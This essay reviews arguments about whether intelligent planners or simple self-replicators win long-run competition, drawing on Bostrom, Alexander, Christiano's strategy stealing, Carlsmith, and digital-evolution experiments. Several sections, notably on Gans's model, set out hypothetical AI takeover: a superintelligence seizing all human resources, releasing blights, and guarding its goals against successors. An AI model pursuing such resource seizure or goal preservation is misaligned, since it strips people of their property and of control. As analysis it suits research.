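Several writers fear that this kind of competition would gradually remove everything people care about. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways this could happen. In the first, human minds run as software and can copy themselves and buy standard modules for mental tasks. If the modules did these tasks more cheaply, minds that outsourced more of themselves would do better, perhaps until no conscious being was left. In the second, conscious beings survive but give up art, play and humour because constant work pays better.

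Bostrom also pointed out that a type of being can lose either by dying out or by continuing to grow while its share of the total shrinks towards zero. The reinvestment calculation gives the second result, which is much less alarming if what matters is the number of happy beings, but much more alarming if the growing majority can later take what the minority owns.

Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* describes rats that arrive on an island full of food and spend some of their time making art. Their numbers grow until the island can't feed any more. Then some rats give up art to spend longer looking for food, and fewer of them die. After enough generations, no rat makes art, and any group that tries to revive it dies out. Alexander thinks the same happens whenever competitors can sacrifice something they value for an advantage, and he gives examples including sweatshops and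 arms races.

The rats only have to give up art once the island is full. While food is plentiful, the artists become a smaller share of the population but can keep increasing in number, like the agent that reinvests 90%. Alexander says that real evolution is less harsh than the ideal case. His example of cancer is closer to a contest between simple and complex replicators. A cancer cell puts its resources into copying itself instead of serving the body, and its descendants can crowd out the other cells. But cancer cells usually die with the body they kill, and the immune system destroys many potential cancers before that. So the simpler strategy can win inside a body and still lose over a longer period.

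Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. This is a reasonable reply for people, who can reward cooperation and punish cheating, but it doesn't work against a replicator that can't respond to reward or punishment.

Gómez-Emilsson (2017) states the worry in its most general form in *The Universal Plot*. He defines a *pure replicator* as an intelligence that doesn't care whether its own conscious states, or anyone else's, feel good or bad, and that "invests all of its energy and resources into surviving and reproducing". Its main advantage is that it puts no resources into making the world better. When intelligences compete, a pure replicator can always use the most efficient system for processing information, while an altruistic one will sometimes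 reject that system because it would suffer. He concludes that evolution pushes intelligences towards becoming pure replicators.

According to Gómez-Emilsson, pure replicators survive better only as long as altruism doesn't improve the chances of reproducing. An environment could reward altruists, for instance because others prefer to trade with them. But he worries that a similar environment without such rewards would produce more efficient competitors, which could invade and destroy the arrangement that protected the altruists. Whether they would succeed depends on how much efficiency the altruists give up and how well they defend themselves, and he doesn't estimate either.

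These texts support simple replicators less than they may seem to. The winners in Bostrom's scenarios can be extremely capable, and Gómez-Emilsson's pure replicator is an intelligence by definition. Agents lose when their goals take resources away from growth. By the same reasoning, a highly intelligent agent that pursued only expansion could outcompete both an altruist and a bacterium. The case for the simple replicator therefore also has to show that this agent's thinking uses more resources than it brings in, which is the argument about overhead again.

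These writers think the outcome could be avoided. Gómez-Emilsson expects pure replicators to take over unless a singleton forms early. Bostrom thought that steering evolution away from these futures would probably require a singleton, and Alexander put his hope in a superintelligence that shares human values. A singleton could protect art or happiness without growing as fast as possible, because it would have no rivals to keep up with. It would have to form before the pure replicators became too strong to stop, and then keep new ones from getting started.

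## The case that the intelligent agent can copy the simpler one's strategy

The argument that spending resources on a goal slows growth doesn't apply to a patient agent, which can put off pursuing its goal until the competition is over. This is an example of what Paul Christiano calls *strategy stealing*, in which an agent does what its rival does but keeps its own goal.

### From board games to shares of the future

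Mathematicians use the term "strategy stealing" for an argument about games like noughts and crosses, where both players have the same moves and an extra mark never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy as if she were the second player. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy. The argument doesn't work for chess, because having to move sometimes leaves a player worse off.

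Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, borrowed the term "strategy-stealing" for a competition between humans and AI systems that don't share their goals. He assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a comparable strategy that would gain them a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning resources useful for many different goals. If so, people who start with 99% of the world's resources, and whose own AI systems do what they want, can expect to keep about 99%.

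The mathematical support comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Each player in these games picks an action, and the players then divide a fixed total. The games are symmetric, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. Suppose 25 players out of 100 form one coalition and the other 75 form another. The 75 can split into three groups of 25 and have each group independently follow the smaller coalition's plan. All four groups then expect the same share, so the smaller coalition can't expect more than a quarter. In general, a coalition with at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players, for a whole number $k$ above 1, can guarantee itself an expected share of

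$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

When the two sides are equal in size, $k = 2$, so an agent that copies its rival can expect half. An agent with 65% of the players can't always do better, because in some games, as a commenter on Taylor's post pointed out, a coalition just short of two-thirds gets no more than half.

A minority has no such guarantee. In one of Taylor's games, everyone names a number, and those who name the most popular one split the total. A majority can secretly agree on a random number, which the minority can only guess. With 1,000 numbers to choose from, the minority can expect at most a thousandth of the total.

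Taylor found her theorem difficult to apply to the real world because the best way to gain resources depends on where an agent is and what it has, so it isn't obvious how to translate one agent's plan into another's circumstances. This is a serious problem when the rival is a bacterium, because its strategy depends on having a bacterium's body. An intelligent agent could copy the bacterium's strategy by reinvesting everything it gathers, or by building replicators of the same kind. It could also reduce itself to a simple replicator, but then nothing would be left to pursue its original goal.

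### Growing first and spending later

Reinvesting everything is the easiest of these to analyse. In the earlier example of two agents earning 10% a year, the spender used about 900 times its starting stock on its goal over the century. Even if the spender then used everything it had left on that goal, its total would be less than half of what a patient agent would have for the same goal after reinvesting all its income.

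Some goals must be met sooner. An agent that wants to feed today's hungry people gains nothing from having more resources in a century. In response, Christiano considers only what people want for the long term. People who care less about the distant future would have less influence over it, but he sees this as a one-time loss that doesn't affect the rest of the argument. The researcher Wei Dai replied in the comments that the loss could still include much of the future's potential value.

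Christiano's post lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. For example, AI systems that reliably do what people want may be less capable than ones that don't. Humans are also physically vulnerable and often bad at coordinating. In the comments, Christiano added that people might give their resources to an AI with other goals because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". Some readers thought that little of the assumption remained after so many exceptions.

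Most of these exceptions are about humans, so they matter less for a single agent with one clear goal and no fragile body. Wei Dai also worried that people might not understand an AI's strategy well enough to copy it. A simple replicator's strategy is much easier to understand, but an agent that knows how a bacterium grows may still lack the equipment to grow the same way.

### When an agent can't or won't copy

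In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed ways that strategy stealing could fail. He was most worried about pure expanders, which might burn resources for speed that agents with other uses for those resources would save. His other examples mostly concern agents with good values competing against ruthless ones, but they also apply to competition with replicators.

Some agents follow moral rules against actions such as lying, stealing or killing, even when breaking the rules would help them win. A ban on lying hardly matters against a bacterium, which can't be deceived in the ordinary sense. But a ban on taking what belongs to others could matter a lot, because a goo that eats every farm it reaches has more food than an agent that eats only the farms it owns. A paperclip maximizer would have no such rule, so this problem comes from the agent's goals rather than its intelligence.

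Even without strict rules, an agent may dislike the effects of the winning strategy. Carlsmith mentions strategies that involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. For example, an agent that wants to preserve forests might face a rival goo that lives on plants. To grow as the goo does, the agent would have to eat the forests. It could sacrifice some of them to save the rest, but copying the goo completely would destroy the forests it wants to preserve.

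Another agent may have something fragile to protect, such as human bodies in Carlsmith's example. A replicator that poisons the air or spreads disease can destroy what the agent cares about without fighting the agent. The agent can't retaliate in the same way, because the replicator has nothing it wants to protect. Guarding a fixed number of people would take a shrinking share of the agent's resources as it grew, so this is mainly a problem early on, or when one successful attack would be enough to destroy what the agent is protecting.

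Unlike a bacterium, an agent also has a goal that it must make sure its later versions and copies keep. Checksums like those described earlier can catch accidental copying errors with few resources, but they can't detect whether a deliberate change has altered the goal, so an agent that learns or redesigns itself needs a harder kind of check. Growing first and spending later makes goal drift more dangerous. If a few copies come to value growth for its own sake, they will keep growing when the others switch to making paperclips, and will outgrow them. Carlsmith thinks competition creates pressure toward valuing growth in this way.

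He also suggests that people may be easier to win over to some values than to others. This could help a simple replicator that spreads by persuasion, such as a chain letter, but not one like a bacterium. A chain letter's promise of good luck may spread further than a careful argument for a complicated goal. An intelligent agent could write its own chain letter, unless its goal requires it to be honest or people to understand what they are supporting.

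Finally, a rival can gain by being less cautious. An agent might stop to consider whether its strategy is a mistake by its own standards, while a less reflective one keeps growing. How much this matters depends on the doubling time. If both double once a year, an agent that pauses for a week will be only about 1.3% smaller than it would have been. If they double every minute, a ten-minute pause leaves it about 1,000 times smaller.

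Carlsmith admitted that his argument is slightly unfair, because he can choose the rival after seeing the agent's weaknesses. Many rivals will also have moral rules or fragile things to protect. But a simple replicator has neither and never pauses to reflect, so this objection is weaker here than in a contest between two planners.

### Letting a replicator do the work

After the talk, a listener asked Carlsmith whether agents that want only to consume resources have to be very intelligent. Carlsmith replied that they would need to build spaceships to consume everything. He accepted that something like grey goo was possible, and noted that viruses already kill people. He was more concerned about a superintelligence that valued only growth, because its rivals would gain no advantage from being intelligent.

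The listener suggested that a superintelligence could "just" start a blight each time it reached a new galaxy, which might be the most efficient way to consume the galaxy. Carlsmith asked whether the blight would have to fight other beings, whether those beings would be intelligent, and whether it would meet new problems and how quickly and efficiently it could solve them. He thought it plausible that a blight would eventually need intelligence if it faced enough competition. He also allowed that a blight could be a *local maximum*, meaning a strategy that beats every slight variation on it even though a very different strategy might do better.

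The listener's idea keeps the thinking in one place, as does Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that builds its own nanotechnology. This makes it a strong reply to the argument from overhead, because the blight would grow as fast as any other replicator of the same design.

People have already used a self-replicator for their own ends. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to kill the rabbits that had overrun the country. It spread without further direction and at first killed nearly every rabbit it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become common, because a rabbit that lived longer had more time to pass the virus on. The rabbits were also evolving resistance. The virus did much of what people wanted, but selection then favoured the strains that spread best, even though they were less deadly.

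Australians used the virus to kill rabbits, so they didn't need to get any materials from it. An agent that wants to make paperclips needs the steel. If the blight uses everything it gathers to make more blight, releasing it gives the agent nothing to build with unless the agent can harvest the blight or shut it down.

A simple replicator is easier to control than an intelligent helper because it won't plot to disable an off switch, but it can evolve. Suppose the replicator has about a trillion copies, the agent releases a poison, and one copy in a billion happens to be resistant. Roughly 1,000 copies survive, and if they double every minute and still have food, there are a trillion again in half an hour and the poison no longer works. More accurate copying would make resistant mutants rarer, but the agent would have to build that accuracy into every copy.

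### Gans's model of an AI that refuses to delegate

An intelligent agent may foresee this kind of trouble and decide not to delegate. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans built a model in which a paperclip-making AI makes that decision.

Gans's model starts with a "jungle" economy, an idea from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. Doing so uses up no resources, and weaker agents can't form alliances. If an AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it takes everything. An AI that can only use steel would leave other materials alone, so Gans lets it invest in research on how to turn them into paperclips.

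He then asks how the AI would become strong. It starts with a strength of 0 and can buy a strength of $y$ for $c(y)$ units of resources. Write $f(s)$ for the resources that humans of strength $s$ own. The AI then chooses $y$ to maximize what it takes minus what it spends:

$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y)$$

Suppose humans have strengths from 0 to 1 and own 100 units in total, spread evenly across those strengths, so an AI of strength $y$ can take $100y$ units. If reaching strength $y$ uses up $40y^2$ units, the AI goes to 1 and keeps 60. If it uses up $100y^2$, the AI stops at one half and keeps 25, because overpowering the stronger half of humanity would use up 75 more units and bring in only 50. Gans shows that the AI takes everything if each increase in strength brings in more than it uses up. The AI must also fund each increase from what it has already taken, so it must be able to take from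 the weakest humans without using up any units.

Up to this point the AI can strengthen itself directly. Gans now adds two assumptions:

- An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals.
- Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

The paperclip AI therefore has to decide whether to switch on a power-seeking AI. Gans says that a control problem exists when the new AI has different interests from its maker, wants more resources than its maker and all weaker agents own, and is stronger than its maker. A power-seeking AI meets all three conditions. It would take the paperclip AI's resources and everyone else's, and use them to gain more power. Requiring it to hand over whatever it doesn't need wouldn't help, because it would need everything. The paperclip AI expects no paperclips if it switches on the power-seeking AI and some if it doesn't,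 so it leaves the new AI off.

Research AIs are safe to switch on because they have no power, so their maker can withhold resources from them. They also won't create a power-seeking AI, for the same reason their maker won't. The paperclip AI can gain resources only by trading with humans, who will trade only if they benefit.

Gans doubts that the paperclip AI could solve the problem by giving the power-seeker the goal of serving it. He argues that the power-seeker could never be certain its job was finished, and that switching itself off might be irreversible, so it would keep gathering power in case it needed more. This is possible, but he doesn't show that a superintelligent designer couldn't build a helper that stops once it is almost certain the job is done.

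The result mainly depends on the assumption that self-improvement requires a separate AI with a different goal. Gans accepts that an AI that could improve itself while staying committed to its original goal would again take everything, but he leaves open whether that is possible. An AI might also avoid the problem by running more copies of itself. The copies' interests could drift apart over time, but they would start with the same goal, which is much better for the original AI than relying on one with a different goal.

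In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), law professor Peter Salib questions the usual view that a capable AI will naturally try to become more capable. He thinks an AI could lose its goals by rewriting itself, just as it could by building a successor, and the new version wouldn't want to change back. He makes an exception for an AI that can read goals directly from a system's inner workings and monitor them as they change. Salib also told the Lawfare podcast that runaway self-improvement is less of a danger if AI systems learn to recognise the risk to their goals before they can improve themselves, because an AI that learned to improve itself first would have no reason to hold back.

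Gans's argument is weaker in one respect when applied to the blight. His paperclip AI has no strength of its own, but an agent that designs a simple replicator might keep a reliable way to destroy it. If so, the replicator isn't stronger than its maker, and the control problem disappears. The argument applies again if the replicator can evolve to overcome its maker's defences.

The model also leaves out a disadvantage of refusing to delegate, because its paperclip AI has no competitor that would release a power-seeking AI anyway. If there were such competitors, the AIs that didn't care about keeping their goals would grow first, and the careful ones would then face stronger rivals. A simple replicator is an extreme case, since it makes copies regardless of what they will do to it. If Gans is right, an agent may understand its rival's strategy perfectly and still have good reason not to copy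 it.

### How close to equal a copy can get

Suppose an agent does copy the replicator, and none of these obstacles stops it. It still has to pay for its thinking, and the result depends heavily on whether that overhead grows. Let $x_0$ be the agent's starting stock, $g$ the growth rate it shares with the replicator, and $m$ a fixed amount that it uses for thinking per unit of time. Its stock after time $t$ is

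$$x(t) = \left(x_0 - \frac{m}{g}\right)e^{gt} + \frac{m}{g}$$

In the long run, this is the same as starting with $m/g$ less. If thinking takes a tenth of the agent's initial income and that amount never grows, the agent ends up about 10% smaller than a rival that started equal, with about 47% of their combined resources. If every copy has to think, the overhead stays at a tenth of a growing income, and the agent keeps falling further behind, like the thinkers in the earlier toy case. Copying the simpler agent's strategy therefore works best for an agent that can do its thinking in one place.

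Copying the simpler replicator's strategy doesn't make up for a late start, because the ratio between the two populations stays the same as long as both grow at the same rate.

Near equality also doesn't give the agent control over the replicator, and without control it may never get to use the resources it has saved. A bacterium can't agree to stop racing and divide the resources, as another planner could, and it will keep growing wherever it finds food. If the agent starts making paperclips while the replicator is still expanding, the agent begins to fall behind. It can safely stop growing only if it can defend what it holds or destroy the replicator.

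## The case that there is no single ranking

In the discussion after his talk, Joe Carlsmith doubted that there is a single scale of competitiveness, which the three answers so far rely on. He said that A can beat B and B can beat C while C still beats A. He also pointed out that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

The shark and the gorilla show that the winner can depend on the setting, but there could still be one ranking at sea and another on land. A loop, as in rock, paper, scissors, rules out a ranking even when the setting never changes. Mathematicians call such a contest *intransitive*. If planners and simple replicators are part of loops like this, nobody can say which of them wins without knowing what else is competing.

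### Why no single plankton takes over

In a keynote in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge used plankton to answer Scott Alexander's fear that competition turns every competitor into the same growth-maximizer. Many kinds of plankton live in the sea, and none has replaced the rest. Yet this is where Alexander's fear should be most likely to come true, because plankton compete fiercely for light and food in a sea that is much the same everywhere.

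Millidge gave several reasons for thinking there is no single ranking. A species that is already good at something usually gains less from getting better at it. He thinks this also holds for intelligence, so he doubts that an AI could improve itself into an unbeatable lead. Energy is limited, so an organism that puts more into one ability has less for the others, which favours specialists. Each new species also creates openings for others, as a large animal does for the bacteria in its gut.

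His last reason is *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a type's success depends on how common it and its rivals are. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Individuals meet at random, and each scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 against its own type. If the population is 80% A, 10% B and 10% C, the average scores are:

- A: $0.1 - 0.1 = 0$
- B: $0.1 - 0.8 = -0.7$
- C: $0.8 - 0.1 = +0.7$

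A has spread so widely that most encounters are now with A. This favors C, which does better as A becomes more common.

This explains why one kind of plankton doesn't eliminate the others, but it explains less about control. No kind of plankton can plan, and an outside species could still decide how many of each kind survive in a sea with thousands of kinds. A counter to the leading type also has to exist already or evolve before the leader finishes, and Krueger's goo would finish in less than an hour and a half.

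Millidge was hopeful that competing AIs would learn to cooperate, because groups usually beat individuals. A commenter on his talk replied that human cooperation works while humans are the only players, and would collapse once "flexible, selfish, fast replicators" arrived.

### Bombers, copiers and scanners

Core War, a game from 1984, has a well-known loop of strategies in which each beats the next, and one of them is a self-copier. Players write short programs, called warriors, that fight inside a simulated computer. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rules. The memory is a ring of about 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. A warrior starts with one process, a marker for the instruction it will run next, and the warriors take turns running one instruction each. The DAT instruction kills any process that tries to run it, and a warrior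 is out when it has no processes left. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, including those holding another warrior's code.

Corewar Docs' *Strategies* page explains the three main designs and why each tends to beat one of the others.

A *bomber* writes DAT instructions across the memory without checking what is there. The original bomber, Dwarf, is only four cells long. It takes three turns per bomb and hits every fourth cell, so it goes once around a ring of 8,000 cells in 6,000 turns.

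A *copier* writes copies of itself around the memory and starts a process in each. It tends to beat bombers because losing a few copies doesn't stop the rest. The remaining copies run faster, since the warrior's turns are split among fewer processes, and eventually one of them overwrites the bomber.

A *scanner* reads the memory until it finds something, then attacks that spot. A simple one checks every tenth cell, taking two turns per check, so it can search the whole ring in 1,600 turns, about a quarter of the time Dwarf needs to bomb it. Scanners tend to beat copiers by planting instructions that make a copier start useless processes. These slow down the working copies, and the scanner then wipes the memory. But scanners do badly against bombers, because every bomb is a false alarm and a scanner is usually a longer program, which makes it easier to hit.

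The scanner is the closest of the three to an intelligent agent, since it senses before it acts. It beats the simple replicator, as people who back intelligence would expect, but loses to the bomber, which senses nothing. *My First Corewar Book* notes that players who tried to write intelligent warriors often complained about bombers, and concludes that "frenzied maniacs can often kill the slow brooding kind". However, no scanner makes plans, since human authors planned all three designs, including the replicators.

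Combining designs doesn't automatically break the loop. In *Paper - Stone - Scissors Trilogy*, a player called wangsawm estimated that a hybrid performs at roughly the average of its parts. A cross between a bomber and a scanner might do better against copiers but worse against pure bombers and pure scanners.

Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, write warriors and repeatedly modify them, keeping the best of each behavioural type for further changes. They first ran 294 separate searches of 1,000 steps, each aimed at one human-written warrior. Between them, the resulting programs beat or tied 283 of the 294. But the average program beat or tied only 28%, so most were specialists fitted to one opponent.

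Kumar and colleagues then did 96 longer runs in which each new warrior had to fight earlier champions from the same run. Over successive rounds, the champions did better against a set of 317 human-written warriors. One program beat about 80% of them and lost to about 15%. Kumar and colleagues also counted loops of three, where one champion beat a second, the second beat a third and the third beat the first. There were 77% fewer loops when new warriors faced up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest.

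So at least some loops come from narrow experience, and a design that has to cope with many opponents gets closer to being good in general. But the trend towards one general style was weak and only showed up when many runs were pooled. On average, the warriors that started the most processes did best, probably because an opponent has to stop every one, so the general style doesn't favor the planner either.

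In early tests, larger language models weren't significantly better than smaller ones at designing Core War programs. This result may be specific to Core War, where tiny changes to a program can reverse the outcome, or to the models tested, which are well behind those of late 2026.

### Parasites in Tierra

In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated world that he started with a single self-copying program of 80 instructions. Copying errors and other random changes to the code then produced new designs. When the computer's memory filled up, a routine called the "reaper" removed old or faulty programs.

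Short programs take less time to copy, and short ones soon evolved. According to the University of Delaware Messenger, a publication of Ray's university, the smallest had only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Much longer programs also appeared, including one of over 23,000 instructions, but some quickly went extinct. So far this resembles the RNA that shrank in a test tube.

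But programs in Tierra could also run their neighbours' code, so a parasite of about 45 instructions could reproduce without working copying code of its own by using a host's. It was only a little over half as long as the ancestor, so it took less time to copy and could outbreed its hosts. When parasites became common, though, hosts became scarce, and many parasites failed to find one. With mutation switched off, the two populations rose and fell in cycles, like those of predators and prey.

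With mutation turned on, some hosts became immune to parasites. An archived description from Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology, explains how. A program needs its starting position and length to copy itself. Immune hosts had copying code that did not retain this information, so a parasite that ran the code lost the record of its own position and length. The hosts measured themselves again before every copy, which used extra processor time. Immunity often spread anyway and devastated the parasites.

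In some runs, parasites then evolved that also measured themselves again. Some hosts became hyper-parasites, which let a parasite run their code and then used its processor time to copy themselves. Later, programs evolved that could reproduce only in cooperating groups, as did cheats that exploited those groups. Ray (1995) emphasised that all this evolved from an ancestor that contained only code for self-replication.

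None of these strategies was best against every other. The extra measuring is a small example of overhead that was worth having because there were parasites nearby. Without parasites, a host would presumably do better to skip it.

Parasites can also leave each other worse off. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) started with 16,384 programs made of random bytes and gave each one 24 units of energy per round. Every instruction uses one unit, and an efficient program can copy itself with about 11. One instruction, STEAL, takes energy from a partner but wastes a fifth of it. Suppose each theft takes 16 units. After copying themselves, two programs that don't steal gain 13 units each. If only one steals, it gains 25.8 and its partner loses 3. If both steal, each gains 9.8.

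On these numbers, stealing is the better choice whatever the partner does, but it stayed rare in the experiments. Jha and colleagues explain that a program's speed depends on its share of the energy, and that theft drains the supply both partners need for copying. Programs that didn't steal built up reserves over many rounds, and could then run fast enough to overwrite a thief before it finished. They too reproduced by overwriting their partners, but they didn't destroy energy when they did so.

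### When the slower copier wins

Even between two simple replicators, the faster one doesn't always win. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (Wilke and colleagues, 2001) tested this in Avida, another world of self-copying programs that compete for processor time. The researchers evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart.

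Wilke and colleagues then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12, the slower program won once the rate was high enough.

Caltech, where several of the researchers worked, described the fast programs as sitting on a high, narrow peak, where a small step in almost any direction means a long fall. The slow ones were on a lower but flatter hill, so their mutants still worked fairly well. A simple version of the mathematics extends the formula for the error threshold. Let $w$ be a program's copying speed, $U$ the average number of mutations per copy, and $d$ the share of mutations that are fatal. About $e^{-Ud}$ of the copies then survive, and the slow program wins if

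$$w_{\text{slow}}\,e^{-U d_{\text{slow}}} > w_{\text{fast}}\,e^{-U d_{\text{fast}}}$$

which is the same as

$$U > \frac{\ln(w_{\text{fast}}/w_{\text{slow}})}{d_{\text{fast}} - d_{\text{slow}}}$$

Suppose the fast program copies itself 1.5 times as fast as the slow one, but 80% of mutations kill it, compared with 40% for the slow one. The slow program then wins whenever there is more than about one mutation per copy ($0.405/0.4 \approx 1.01$), and the fast one wins below that rate.

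This result weakens the argument that whatever copies fastest must take over, because a growth rate measured in gentle conditions may not predict the winner in harsh ones. It doesn't show that intelligence wins, since neither program could think.

Self-replicators that readily evolve faster copying can also be worse at evolving new abilities. LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, checked a billion random Avida programs, each 15 instructions long, and found 75 that could copy themselves. All but one fell into two groups that copied themselves in different ways. One group evolved faster copying more readily but was worse at evolving to do logical calculations, while the opposite was true of the other group. Which group has better prospects depends on what the environment rewards.

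### Copying and arithmetic in 32 bytes

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, 2026) made self-replication and calculation compete for space inside one program. They filled 32 grids with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each and gave each grid its own polynomial to calculate. A program that got the right answers had a 100% chance of being chosen to interact with another, less a small penalty for long running times, and one that failed had a 30% chance. In an interaction, the computer joined two programs together and ran the result, which could overwrite one of them with the other. Nothing copied a program automatically, so a correct answer only gave a program more chances to interact.

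The first successful copiers were crude chains of instructions that copied two bytes at a time and took up all 32 bytes, leaving no room for arithmetic. As they spread in this early period, the number of polynomials that the population could solve fell, because a program that can't copy itself gets overwritten however good its arithmetic is.

Later, a much more compact copier took over. It used a single instruction that moves a whole block of memory, so it needed only a few bytes and left the rest free for calculation. It also survived mutations better, so it took over even when there were no problems to solve, although more slowly. When there were problems to solve, the programs that came to dominate the grids tended to both copy themselves and do calculations.

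When Cicala and colleagues removed the block-copying instruction and its close relatives, the programs evolved a more complicated compact copier that had to run its own loop. When they had no arithmetic problems to solve, this copier had not replaced the crude one after ten million rounds. Demand for arithmetic therefore shaped how programs copied themselves as well as what else they did.

Having to copy themselves limited the programs' problem-solving. When the system made the copies instead, programs could use all their space for arithmetic, and the population solved more of the hard polynomials.

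How well the result generalizes depends on the researchers' choice of reward for solving the task. Under the standard settings, even a correct program that used all 512 of its allowed steps had a 70% chance of interacting, more than twice that of a program that failed. With a smaller reward, the code for arithmetic might not have been worth the space it took up. The result also may not extend to planning, which is much harder than calculating a fixed polynomial.

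### A virus that steers a dog

Outside computers, some very simple replicators control far more complex animals. The rabies virus has five genes, encoded in about 12,000 bases of RNA. After a bite, it travels along the nerves to the brain and also reaches the salivary glands. Many infected dogs become aggressive and have trouble swallowing, so saliva full of virus collects in the mouth. When the dog bites another animal, the virus spreads.

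The rabies virus has no model of dogs or of biting. Over many generations, variants left more descendants if their effects on the host happened to help them spread. The dog's brain, legs and teeth do everything that looks purposeful, so the virus depends on a host much more complex than itself. A more intelligent host isn't safer once symptoms begin, since rabies is then almost always fatal in humans too.

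Before that point, intelligence helps a great deal, though mostly through what other people have worked out. Prompt vaccination after a bite nearly always prevents rabies, and people have cleared it from foxes in most of western Europe by scattering bait containing vaccine. But human control of the virus varies by place. It still kills an estimated 59,000 people a year, mainly in parts of Asia and Africa where many dogs are unvaccinated and treatment is hard to get.

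### A player who can change the rules

Humans used the fox bait to change the conditions the virus needed to spread. No program in these contests could do anything similar. A copier in Core War couldn't make the memory bigger, and a host in Tierra couldn't alter the reaper or switch off the computer. Ray could have done either, but he wasn't competing. None of these experiments included a general planner, so none tests how one would do against a simple replicator.

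A planner could in principle have evolved in some of these worlds. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, his main paper on Tierra, Ray noted that similar sets of instructions can carry out any computation, which suggested to him that evolving code could reach any level of complexity. Instead, evolution produced short copiers, parasites and defences against parasites. This is weak evidence against planners, because the worlds were small and offered little to plan for, and a program of 15 instructions or 32 bytes is too short to contain a model of anything.

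An agent can also beat a loop without changing any rules if it finds out what it is facing before it commits. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random beats an opponent who always plays rock a third of the time, while a player who notices the pattern wins every round after that. But the agent also needs to have the right response available. Carrying every response makes it bigger and slower, like Core War's hybrids, and building one when needed works only if the opponent leaves enough time. Humans kill tens of millions of sharks a year, despite being no better in the water than Carlsmith's gorilla, because they had time to invent boats and nets.

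Millidge accepts that his argument has a limit of this kind. Rivals can join forces against an agent that is stronger than each of them, or evolve ways to counter it, but neither would work against an agent that is stronger than all of them combined. He thinks the world may end up with such a singleton, because nothing left could remove it. He also thinks AI could overcome one of the main obstacles to growing that large, because it could send out copies of itself, whereas a pharaoh had to rely on ambitious generals and officials.

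## What intelligence costs in growth and reproduction

Humans had to feed their brains during the long time it took them to invent boats and nets. The earlier examples assumed that thinking uses a tenth of an agent's income, but nobody has measured the actual fraction for a planner competing with a bacterium. Biologists have, however, bred animals that learn better than their relatives and checked what else changed. They have also compared how fast large-brained and small-brained species can multiply.

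### Fruit flies bred to learn

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, bred flies for better learning over 51 generations. They offered each generation an orange-flavoured jelly and a pineapple-flavoured jelly, and made one of them bitter. A few hours later they offered both without the bitterness, and raised only the eggs laid on the jelly that had not been bitter before. They changed which flavour was bitter from generation to generation, so an inborn preference for one fruit didn't help, and flies had to remember which jelly had been bitter.

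In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2003) made larvae compete for scarce food, and fewer survived from the high-learning populations than from the control populations. Crossing the high-learning populations with each other didn't remove the difference, so inbreeding wasn't the cause. The larvae had no egg-laying decisions to make, which suggests that merely having the ability to learn put them at a disadvantage. In *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) found that using the ability was a further disadvantage, because flies from the high-learning populations laid fewer eggs if they repeatedly had to learn.

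Burger, Kolß and colleagues found in *Learning ability and longevity* (2008) that the high-learning flies also had lifespans about 15% shorter than those of the controls. They also found that flies from populations bred for long life were almost 40% worse at learning when young.

Abilities other than learning can also carry a disadvantage that goes unnoticed until food runs short. *Parallel and costly changes to cellular immunity* describes flies bred to resist parasitic wasps. With plenty of food, their larvae competed as well as any others. With a tenth as much food, they survived less than half as often as the controls. Almost any ability uses resources that a hungry larva could use to grow.

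Better learning doesn't always have such noticeable drawbacks, however. *What are the costs of learning?* reports an experiment on wasps that lay their eggs in other insects. The wasps bred for fast learning lived as long as the controls, had the same fat reserves and produced as many eggs. Their learning declined once the researchers stopped selecting for it, so fast learning was probably a slight disadvantage. But the wasps lived in comfortable conditions, and the results with flies suggest that a food shortage might have revealed a larger one.

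### Guppies bred for larger brains

In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs and Benefits*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) selected for brain size, rather than for learning as in the fly experiments, and then tested learning. They started with three separate groups of 75 breeding pairs. Since they could measure a brain only by dissection, they let each pair breed first, then kept the young of the 15 pairs with the largest brains for their body size and the 15 with the smallest. After two generations, the brains of the large-brained and small-brained lines differed in size by 9%.

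To test learning, the researchers put food beside a card with either two or four symbols on it, then checked whether a fish would swim to the right card when there was no food. Large-brained females did better, but large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced about a fifth fewer young in their first brood.

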